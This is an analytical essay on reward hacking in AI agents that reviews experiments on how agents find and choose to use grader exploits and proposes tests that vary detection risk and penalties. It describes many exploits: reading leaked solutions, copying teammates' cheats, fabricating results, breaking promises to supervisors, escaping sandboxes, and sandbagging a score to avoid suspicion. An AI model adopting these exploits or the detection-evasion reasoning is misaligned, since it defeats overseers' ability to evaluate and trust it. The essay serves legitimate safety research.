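In this invented example, the exploit rate rises from 10% at low effort to 25% at high effort when the agent has to find the exploit itself. Two explanations fit those figures equally well, but they predict different results when the evaluator points out the exploit before the run. Pointing it out makes the exploit equally easy to find at every level of effort.

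| What more effort changes | Exploit hidden, low to high effort | Exploit shown, low to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Finding rises from 20% to 50%; the agent takes half of what it finds | 10% to 25% | 50% to 50% |
| The agent finds half; taking rises from 20% to 50% | 10% to 25% | 20% to 50% |

The predictions assume that showing the agent an exploit doesn't change its willingness to take it. This is hard to ensure, because the agent might treat a message about the exploit as permission to use it, or as a trap.

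The closest experiment so far, in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had agents play the word-guessing game Wordle with the secret word stored in a file. In the easiest version, the prompt gave the file's location. In the next, the file was in the agent's home folder, where a single command would list it. Harder versions hid it deeper among decoys, and the hardest also encrypted it. Three of the five models used the file less often as it became harder to find. The other two, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read it in all 30 runs when the prompt gave its location and in no runs at any other level.

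Finding the file took only one more command, which didn't count as a turn in the game, so the extra work can't explain such a sharp drop. Either these two models rarely looked for files, or they interpreted the prompt's mention of the file as an invitation to open it.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) told agents about an exploit and instructed them not to use it. For each of 89 coding and system administration tasks, they put the solution and tests in a folder called "admin" that the agent could open. The table shows the share of runs in which agents accessed those files.

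| Instruction | GPT-5.6-sol | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 44.9% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 47.7% |
| Avoid a possible vulnerability | 15.9% | 25.0% | 11.8% | 17.4% | 59.8% |
| Avoid a possible information leak | 5.7% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 52.3% |
| Do not open solution or test files | 0% | 3.4% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| Do not read the admin folder | 0% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 16.3% |

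The last instruction gives the exact location of the files, yet four of the five models opened them in less than 5% of runs. These models can evidently know about an exploit and not use it when the instructions clearly forbid it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the information, because each more informative instruction was also a clearer ban. Isolating it would require an instruction that mentions the folder in passing without forbidding or inviting its use.

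Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the vulnerability more often after the vaguest warning than with no warning. The warning may have prompted the model to search for it, but the 12-point gap could also be chance, since there were fewer than 90 runs of each kind.

Showing the agent how the grader works can also make exploits easier to find. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, reports that an early version of o3 used exploits in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It did so in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where the agent could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and may also have led the model to consider bypassing it. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but its code instead searched the running grader for the correct answer and returned that.

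METR notes that RE-Bench is also harder than HCAST and that different software ran the agent. The detection methods differed too. On RE-Bench, people checked the highest-scoring runs for exploits, then read every run in the task families where they had found them. On HCAST, they reviewed only the runs that a language model had flagged. This difference probably explains little of the gap, because the flagging method caught four of five known exploits in a small check on another model's runs. A fairer test would run the same tasks twice, once with the scoring code visible and once with it hidden.

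### Seeing another agent's exploit

Agents that work in teams can also learn about exploits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna at medium effort. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade special cases for the tests and told the agent to stop and report the problem if it couldn't complete the task. Agents that cheated usually wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

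Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Agents in teams could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, which was labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. When an agent saw an accepted cheat, it cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% when it saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6-terra's rate rose less, from 17% to 58%.

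The teammate's code may have shown the agent a method it had not thought of, or the accepted label may have signalled that the team tolerated cheating. Vaid's experiments offer evidence for both explanations.

Agents often copied cheats that nobody had approved, which supports the first explanation. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. Showing a lone agent a working cheat, without saying where it came from, raised cheating from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60. That increase is modest and barely distinguishable from chance, but a teammate's example cannot explain it.

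However, the label also made a large difference when the code stayed the same. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate cut copying from 96% to 68%. The most informative experiment showed lone agents no code and told them only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such statement. Finding the exploit was not the main obstacle in these tasks, since at least 44% of agents could work it out for themselves, and most of those would probably not have used it without the statement.

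An agent's willingness to cheat need not depend on a social norm, though. The statement about acceptance also suggested that cheating would work, and the line about the audit suggested that it might be penalized. Either could change how much the agent expected to gain from the exploit. Seeing honest teammates fail could do the same. In an experiment where agents saw a record of six such failures, 14% cheated even though the record contained no cheating to copy, compared with none when the record was empty.

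One result doesn't fit the norm explanation well. In the first experiment, telling agents that the code came from a teammate whose work had been accepted had no effect beyond that of the code itself. The reason may be who wrote the code. Vaid later found that agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

Drawing attention to the flaw could also reduce cheating. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating, the number of cheaters fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. But after the same kind of warning, 82% cheated if the record had already labelled a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record left it unlabelled. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see an accepted cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which shows that it had found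 the flaw and chosen not to exploit it.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem were more likely to cheat on a second, even though the new record was empty. They cheated on the second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). The first agents may have become more willing to cheat, or they may have remembered a method that their notes didn't convey.

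Vaid also connected agents in 12 networks of 256. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents in the network posted warnings, the rate after three rounds was 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so exposure doesn't always lead to cheating.

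Google DeepMind ran into something similar by accident, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The company asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, and the system added every accepted solution to a library that all the agents could study. Because there was no comparison group, we can't tell how many of the cheating agents got the idea from the library.

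Agents may sometimes copy an exploit without recognising it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to exploit a coding grader, then gave other models the small models' code from different tasks as examples. One exploit was a test configuration file that made failing tests report success. The other was a command that ended the tests early and reported that they had passed. Claude Opus 4.7 used a confirmed exploit in 85% of its submissions after ten examples of the configuration file, but in only 19% after ten examples of the exit command. Hu and colleagues suggest that a configuration file looks like an ordinary part of testing, while the exit command looks out of place. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1% with both exploits, but the researchers caution that a model may have a low rate because it failed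 to recognise or implement the exploit, not only because it was unwilling to use it.

Neither Vaid nor Hu et al. compared levels of reasoning effort. Their results show how agents respond to seeing an exploit, but not whether more reasoning would help an agent find one.

### Rerunning the agent from the point of discovery

An evaluator can use a saved run to measure finding and taking separately. To measure finding, the evaluator restarts the run many times from just before the agent discovered the flaw and records the share of reruns in which the agent discovers it again. Restarting from just after the discovery measures taking, as the share of reruns in which the agent exploits the flaw. Repeating this second test at low and high reasoning effort would show whether reasoning changes how often the agent takes an exploit it already knows about.

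In a short project for the MATS research training programme, Gerson and Aditya used reruns to study why o3 exploits. The agent played tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board against a strong opponent. It could pay points for a hint, which was the honest way to get help, or tamper with the game. Gerson and Aditya measured the effect of each step as:

effect of step i = E(m after step i) − E(m before step i)

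Here m is the number of reruns in which the agent took the hint, divided by the number in which it took the hint or exploited. Each average is an estimate from 20 reruns.

They did this for four runs. In the two that ended in an exploit, the step that increased exploiting the most was an attempt to inspect the game engine's source code. In the two that ended with a hint, o3 started the practice game without trying to inspect the code, which made a hint more likely. In one of these runs, the share of hints rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 over a few steps.

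After trying to inspect the engine's code, o3 became more likely to exploit, even though it had learned nothing useful about the game. Gerson and Aditya had compiled the engine, so o3 received only an error message. Perhaps looking for a weakness made o3 more inclined to go on to exploit one, but the experiment doesn't show why the rate rose.

The evidence is also weak. With 20 reruns at each point, a change from 0.5 to 0.8 has a standard error of at least 0.14, and selecting the step with the largest effect tends to exaggerate that effect. Gerson and Aditya found no similar pattern in three runs of GPT-5. In one run, it avoided the charge for hints by calling the hint program directly. None of the 20 reruns from just before that step called the program directly, so the discovery may have been a rare accident.

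EleutherAI tried a related method: writing the beginning of the model's reasoning. At the start of fine-tuning on examples of exploits, GPT-OSS 20B exploited in about 0.03% of attempts. When EleutherAI supplied 100 words of reasoning from a copy of the model trained to exploit, the rate rose to 18.6%. With 100 words written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to encourage the same exploits, it was 0.9%. The problems already contained enough information to work out the exploit, so the 18.6% rate suggests that the model could use an exploit it would normally overlook. But the added reasoning also encouraged the model to exploit, so the test doesn't measure only its ability to find exploits.

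EleutherAI also found that a run may contain no clear moment of discovery. Early in training, 35 of 56 exploits looked accidental, with no words such as "exploit" or "bypass" in the reasoning. Later in training, this was true of only 32 of 192. By then, the first such word typically appeared 41% of the way through the reasoning. A model that stops thinking early might never get that far, but a model with less room to think might also raise the idea sooner.

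In longer tasks, how early an agent finds an exploit depends on where the exploit is. Roth and colleagues found that when agents had received only the vague warning and the answers were in an easily visible folder, half of first exploits occurred in the first quarter of the run. In *BenchShield* (2026), agents usually did some honest work before exploiting. Thaman likewise describes agents coming across exploits as they explore files and scripts during a task. An evaluator therefore has to check each run's log for the point where the agent discovered the exploit, and can't assume that it comes at a particular step.

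### Exploits in plain view and exploits that need a search

If reasoning mainly helps agents find exploits, reasoning effort should matter more when an exploit takes some searching to find. The largest effect of effort so far does come from such a task, in which GPT-5.6-sol had to search a project's stored history for the official fix.

Some exploits take a much longer search. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's technical report on the model, describes 11 BrowseComp problems that a team of agents solved by unintended means. When Anthropic removed the leaked answers and ran these problems again, the agents still solved eight, so they could solve most of the problems without an exploit.

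METR's (2026) estimate of the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured in human working time, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. Both cases show that capable agents can find well-hidden exploits, but not whether the same agents would find fewer with less reasoning.

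Çağatan and Zhao compared GPT-5 mini at medium and high reasoning effort on Boat Race, a test with an exploit in plain view. The agent is supposed to go around a track and gets points for stepping onto tiles marked with arrows. GPT-5 mini found that it could step on and off one tile repeatedly, and it continued even after describing the back-and-forth movement in its reasoning. Its score for actual progress was 12.7 at medium effort and 21.2 at high effort, out of about 45. Çağatan and Zhao call these results comparable, but the gap is large relative to the variation they report at medium effort, so extra reasoning may have somewhat reduced use of the exploit and did not increase it. However, the prompt never told the agent to complete laps, so some of this behaviour may have come from confusion about the goal.

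These results fit the search hypothesis, but the comparison is weak. The studies used different models, tasks, effort levels and measures, any of which could explain the difference. The train puzzles also provide a counterexample, because GPT-5 mini answered with a list of labels more often as effort rose, even though it didn't need to search any files to do so. It may have needed more reasoning to work out that the checker would accept a list, or it may have recognised this from the start and turned to lists only after failing to find a rule.

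An evaluator could make the comparison properly by running one model at low and high effort in the Wordle environments, which hide the exploit file at six levels of difficulty. If reasoning mainly helps with finding exploits, effort should matter little when the file is in plain view and more as the file becomes harder to find, at least until it is too well hidden even for high effort. The evaluator should leave out the version that gives the file's location in the prompt, or add a neutral mention of the file to every prompt, so that apparent permission doesn't distort the result.

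## Testing whether agents weigh expected payoffs

Agents exploit more often when honest work is harder, as they would if they compared the expected payoffs of exploiting and working honestly. But harder tasks also take longer, which gives an agent more chances to come across an exploit. Experiments that change what a model believes its grader rewards provide better evidence. Such a change had a dramatic effect on the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 late in a training run, but a much smaller one earlier in the run. Reasoning training can therefore make a model more responsive to payoffs. It is still unknown whether a given model also becomes more responsive when it thinks for longer.

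### When an exploit pays

Suppose a task gives V points for a pass. An agent that uses an exploit gets V if nobody detects it and loses P points if somebody does, and the probability of detection is p. An agent that works honestly expects to score h, which is lower than V because honest work can fail. The exploit has the higher expected payoff when:

(1 − p)V − pP > h

Solving for p gives the highest risk of detection at which the exploit still pays:

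p < (V − h) ÷ (V + P)

The table shows this threshold for different honest scores and penalties.

| Expected honest score | No penalty | Penalty equal to full credit | Penalty of nine times full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of full credit | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% of full credit | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% of full credit | 90% | 45% | 9% |

An agent that weighs payoffs should exploit more when honest work gets harder, because h falls. It should exploit less when p or P rises. A given percentage increase in p should have more effect than the same increase in P, because a detected agent loses the credit as well as receiving the penalty. Suppose full credit and the penalty are both 1 point and the probability of detection is 10%. The possibility of detection then lowers the expected payoff of exploiting by 0.2 points. Doubling the penalty increases that reduction to 0.3 points, and doubling the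 probability of detection increases it to 0.4.

If there are no checks or penalties, the exploit has a higher expected payoff than honest work whenever honest work might fail. The exploit's payoff can be higher even when honest work is certain to succeed, if the agent also values saving effort. In the log task, o3 could save about six tool calls by copying the answer.

The expected honest score can also change during a run. An agent may start confident, fail several times, and then find that an exploit it had passed over is now the better option. GPT-5 mini's behaviour on the train puzzles fits this pattern, since it listed the labels on puzzles where it had not found a rule. A falling expected honest score would also explain why agents often do some honest work before they exploit.

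The agent's decision depends on its beliefs about these quantities, which can be wrong. Thaman describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build a machine-learning model in five steps. It read the script that checks submissions and worked out that the script never opens the model file. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file. The submission passed the visible checks, but a hidden recalculation caught it. Evaluators therefore shouldn't expect a hidden check to deter even an agent that weighs expected payoffs, unless the agent learns about the check.

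Under the payoff hypothesis, if reasoning helps an agent weigh payoffs, the same change in p, P or h should alter its behaviour more at high reasoning effort than at low effort. The hypothesis doesn't predict whether exploit rates rise or fall with effort, because more reasoning can raise h but can also lower the agent's estimate of p.

Training can also produce habits that look like calculation, as it did in the small model that learned to give empty answers. So if an experiment changes the payoffs and then trains the model on them, either habit or calculation could explain the results. A better test changes only what the model believes about the payoffs, without rewarding any new behaviour.

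### Making honest work harder

Thaman's benchmark has a standard and a hard version of every task. The hard versions have two to ten times as much data, more misleading files, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks, but are meant to have the same exploits. Agents that completed the task honestly needed a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones.

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, and the average across models doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. The payoff hypothesis predicts this increase, and Thaman likewise interprets it as agents turning to exploits when honest solutions become complex enough by comparison.

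However, an agent that makes nearly twice as many tool calls also has nearly twice as many chances to exploit. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how much the rate would have risen for this reason alone, assuming each model had the same small chance of exploiting at every tool call in both versions. If r is the rate on the standard tasks, the expected rate on the hard tasks is 1 − (1 − r)^(23/12).

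| Model | Standard | Hard | Expected from longer runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
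| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

Longer runs could explain the whole increase for the five models trained mainly through reinforcement learning on reasoning (the last five rows). The models that rarely exploited on the standard tasks show a larger increase than this calculation predicts. Difficulty may have made exploits more attractive to these models, although the increase for any one of them could be due to chance.

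The calculation is crude because the tool-call counts are medians for honest runs across all the models, and runs that end in an exploit can be much shorter. But it shows that the hard tasks provide little evidence that reasoning models weigh payoffs. The reasoning models' rates also had the smallest relative increases, rising by a factor of less than two, compared with at least four for models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. If reasoning training had made models more sensitive to payoffs, their rates might have risen by a larger factor than those of the other models, though a rate that starts near zero has more room to multiply.

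The exploits may also have changed slightly. The hard versions add misleading files, which Thaman elsewhere groups with cached answers and other grading material that an agent might find and use. The tighter time limits could also make an agent hurry whether or not it compares payoffs.

An evaluator could separate the effect of difficulty from that of exposure by placing the exploit at a fixed point in the run. For example, every agent could see the same metadata file at its third tool call, and only the work remaining after that would differ. If agents took the exploit more often when more work remained, a longer search couldn't explain the increase.

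### Long tasks and tasks the agent can't check

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, with each step using the previous step's output. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

In the first four steps, an agent can check its own work, for example by confirming that a table has the right number of rows. At the fifth, the grader uses data the agent can't see. For instance, the agent may have to train a model that works on hidden examples. Thaman suggests that agents become more willing to take shortcuts when they can't tell whether their honest work is good enough. In the inequality, this corresponds to a lower estimate of h.

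There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. Thaman ran only five chains of each length on each of 13 models, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five represents about five of 65 chains, with a 95% interval of 3% to 17%. A similar trend with length appeared in chains of much smaller tasks, such as comparing version numbers, where the average rate at length five was 2.3%. Thaman describes no switch to hidden checks at the fifth of these small tasks, so chain length itself may matter.

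Fabricating the output of an earlier step was the most common exploit in the chains. The grader recomputed those outputs and rejected forgeries, so this exploit usually had little chance of earning credit. The system prompt didn't mention monitoring, and the agents may not have known about the grader's checks. The chains therefore show how agents behave when a shortcut looks safe, not how they respond to a known risk.

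Evidence from real use provides some support for the link with difficulty. For a risk assessment in early 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with incidents the companies had reported publicly or privately. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority, either to complete the task or to appear to have done so. Examples include escaping from a restricted environment, getting around safeguards and using resources without permission. The benefit agents sought was usually completing their immediate task, and METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

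This evidence covers more realistic work than a benchmark, but the summary gives no matching rate for easy tasks. Hard tasks also tend to be long, so the problem of exposure remains. And a collection of incidents leaves out cases where an agent admitted failure on a hard task.

The behaviours METR counts as deceptive include choosing a method because it is less likely to be caught, which would be direct evidence that an agent considers detection. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up some credit to reduce the risk of detection, which is the kind of trade-off the inequality describes, but a single case can't show how often agents make it.

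### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

If an agent works out what its grader rewards and acts on that, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using a method they call contrastive synthetic document finetuning. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour.

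Højmark and colleagues used training to teach models a new belief about what the grader prefers, in the way that models learn facts about the world. They did this because models often recognised a test when the preference was stated in the prompt. In one example, GPT-5.5 chose the coding style that users wanted because it thought the conflict between grader and user was a trap.

The researchers first wrote descriptions of imaginary worlds in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In one world, the grader favoured double quotation marks in code and the leadership favoured single ones. A language model extracted the main facts from each description and expanded them into news articles, company memos, academic papers and other documents, with about 4,600 documents on each authority's preference. The researchers then trained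 one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents, and a second copy on documents from a world where the two preferences were reversed.

Finally, they gave both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences. If R is the share of answers that use double quotation marks, the effect is:

R(grader prefers double, leadership prefers single) − R(grader prefers single, leadership prefers double)

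A positive result means the model sided with the grader more than with the leadership. The documents described only what each authority wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. It also received no reward for following the grader during this training.

The method needs the second authority because early tests revealed a problem. A model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users and developers shared it, and adopt the grader's style to be helpful. When the leadership explicitly wants the opposite, helpfulness no longer explains why the model would adopt that style.

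To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the user or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader.

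#### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues compared them on 14 sets of coding tasks involving three style choices with no right answer: which quotation marks to use, how to build lists and how to handle errors. As training went on, the model sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Its choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

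They then made the agent choose between honesty and finishing a task. It had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and it could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards completion | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
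|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 runs, so chance can't explain the change. At the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high when the model believed that the grader rewarded completion. At the late checkpoint, they were nearly 70 times as high. A second test, in which the agent was under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

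The late checkpoint broke its promise in most runs before it had seen any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion barely changed this rate, but learning that the grader rewards honesty reduced it sharply. The model had probably been acting as if completion earned reward, and broke its promise less often once it learned otherwise. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length.

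This is the best evidence so far that a model can act on what it expects a grader to reward, not only on habit. A habit of breaking promises would have persisted when the model's beliefs changed without any new reward. The model might still, however, be following a simple rule, such as "do what the grader wants", without estimating any probabilities. The documents changed which behaviour the grader rewarded, but didn't give a chance of detection or the size of a penalty. A model that drops an exploit after learning that it earns nothing might respond differently to a 10% chance of being caught.

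The experiment compares two stages of training, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of how long a model thinks. Later checkpoints do reason for longer, which could give them more opportunity to recall the documents, but Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility and concluded that it didn't adequately explain the increase. A developer who sees exploits rise during reasoning training should therefore take these results seriously. The results are of little help to someone who has raised the effort setting on a finished model, because the experiment never changed that setting.

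The result also comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The method works less well when the model fails to recall the documents during a task, which happened in some of the more complex settings, so a null result can be hard to interpret. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the researchers didn't broadly compare them before and after.

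#### Models trained to exploit

Højmark and colleagues applied the same method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with a flawed grader. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. When the models chose how to build lists, the average effect of the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to exploit. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

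The documents never mentioned test files or any other exploit, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain a change in how a model builds lists. The gpt-oss model, at least, seems to have learned to pay more attention to the grader's preferences in general. The much smaller effect in Kimi suggests that training can also teach a model to exploit without changing its wider behaviour much. It could also mean that documents about OpenAI's grader and leadership had less influence on a model from another company.

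### The reasons agents give

An agent's written reasoning may not show whether it calculated an exploit's expected payoff or acted out of habit. Among models that showed their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the runs with an exploit, but most of the rationales Thaman quotes are about efficiency.

In one example, the agent decides to look for precomputed results because that would be faster than scanning a large set of logs. In another, it changes a speed test because this is "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". A third agent makes up its results, citing a lack of time. These reasons correspond to two parts of the payoff calculation, the effort that honest work takes and the chance that it fails, but none of the agents considers a penalty.

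These quotations illustrate the types of reasoning that Thaman saw, but they don't show how common each reason was. Thaman describes the longer reasoning samples as synthetic reconstructions of recurring patterns, and the shorter quotations match them closely.

The lack of concern about punishment isn't surprising either, because the agents' instructions mentioned no monitoring or penalty. In several of the samples, though, an agent read the checker to find out what would pass. It was judging whether the exploit would work, which is closely related to the risk of detection.

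Saving effort can't explain every exploit. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. This takes planning and extra work, so it makes more sense as a way to raise the chance of passing than to finish sooner.

Agents sometimes reason about whether an action is allowed instead of about its payoffs. AISI found cases where a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it, and others where it held back. An agent that stops because it believes an action is forbidden may not have weighed payoffs at all, and might still stop if the chance of detection were zero.

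The reasoning closest to the payoff hypothesis appears in an example from the late o3 checkpoint, after the model had learned that the grader rewards completion. Its reasoning included the point that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission that the task couldn't be done, and concluded that it wouldn't, because the tests would fail. The model described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was clear, so it may not be typical.

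The early and late o3 checkpoints discussed their graders in 30% to 32% of runs on tests designed to reveal this behaviour, but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Some of those actions must have come without any written reasoning about the grader. A model can also write down a reason that doesn't influence what it does.

Evidence from inside a model avoids some of these difficulties. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The model seems to have tracked something like the chance that an exploit would work, whether or not it wrote about it. These results don't show how it used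 that information, or whether it also tracked the risk of being caught.

### Varying the risk and the penalty

The most direct test of the payoff hypothesis is to change p and P and see how agents respond. The first similar experiments used simulated financial crimes. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play a stock trader with an illegal tip, and varied the apparent risk of being caught. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024) asked nine models to play the head of a financial company who could misuse customers' money. The models generally responded to changes in expected profits and regulation in the direction that economic theory predicts. But these models are several generations old, and a model playing a criminal in a story may behave differently from an agent trying to pass a test.

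Of recent experiments with agents, Vaid's comes closest to testing whether they weigh expected payoffs. Vaid tested a line saying that an audit had penalised a teammate for cheating. The line reduced copying, but it changed both the apparent risk of being caught and the apparent penalty, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

No published experiment appears to vary the probability of detection, the size of the penalty and the level of reasoning effort together. Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. The prompt would describe the same exploit to every agent in the same words, and would give the chance that an audit would detect it and the number of points the agent would lose if caught.

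Suppose a pass is worth 100 points and the agent solves the task honestly 60% of the time. The table shows how many more points the agent should expect from the exploit than from honest work.

| Chance of detection | No penalty | Penalty of 100 points | Penalty of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +35 | +30 | +15 |
| 20% | +20 | 0 | −60 |
| 50% | −10 | −60 | −210 |

An agent that weighs payoffs should exploit often in the top left of the table and rarely in the bottom right. An agent acting from habit should exploit at about the same rate throughout. An agent that refuses on principle to exploit should have a rate close to zero everywhere.

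To find out what reasoning changes, the evaluator would repeat the experiment at low and high effort and fit a standard model of choice to the results:

P(taken once found) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × gain))

Here the gain is the number in the table divided by 100. The value of a measures how willing the agent is to exploit when both routes have the same payoff, and b measures how strongly the payoffs affect its decision. In the invented example in the next table, half the tasks have a gain of 0.4 and half have a gain of −0.4.

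| Agent | Exploit pays | Exploit doesn't pay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort (a = 0, b = 2) | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| High effort, if reasoning makes payoffs matter more (a = 0, b = 6) | 92% | 8% | 50% |
| High effort, if reasoning makes the agent more willing in general (a = 1, b = 2) | 86% | 55% | 70% |

In the second row, reasoning has greatly changed how the agent decides, but its average exploit rate is still 50%. An evaluator who measured only that average would conclude that effort had no effect. In practice, most test environments have little detection and no penalty, so exploiting nearly always has the higher expected payoff. An agent that weighs payoffs more carefully at high effort would then exploit more, and would look the same as one that had become more willing to cheat. To tell them apart, evaluators need to add tasks where exploiting clearly has the lower expected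 payoff.

Mentioning an audit in the prompt could make an agent suspect a test or remind it that exploits are forbidden, so the evaluator should mention the audit in every version and change only the numbers. The evaluator can measure the effect of the mention itself by including a control version with a 0% chance of detection. The evaluator should not replace the penalty with a threat to shut the agent down if it fails the task. That threat makes honest failure worse for the agent, which lowers the value of honest work and should encourage exploits.

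A penalty in points may have no effect on an agent that isn't trying to maximise its score. And if the agent doesn't believe the stated numbers, its behaviour may stay the same when they change, which the evaluator would mistake for habit. The evaluator could ask a separate set of agents to estimate the risk after reading the same prompt. The evaluator could also adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues and train two copies of a model on documents about audits. One copy would learn that audits catch most exploits, and the other that they catch very few.

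The experiment could also show whether agents respond differently to the certainty and severity of a penalty. In the table of payoffs, a 20% chance of losing 400 points and a 50% chance of losing 100 points both leave the exploit's expected score 60 points below that of honest work. An agent that considers only the expected score should treat these two cases alike. If it exploits less often when detection is more likely, certainty affects its choice independently of the expected score.

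## What research on human deterrence found about certainty and severity

People who consider breaking a rule respond more reliably to the risk of getting caught than to the size of the penalty. This usual summary of the research on crime is broadly right, but most of the evidence for it comes from studies of visible police, who prevent crimes as well as punishing them, and studies of increases in already long prison sentences. Laboratory experiments that compare equal changes in risk and penalty have produced conflicting results.

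### From Beccaria to Becker

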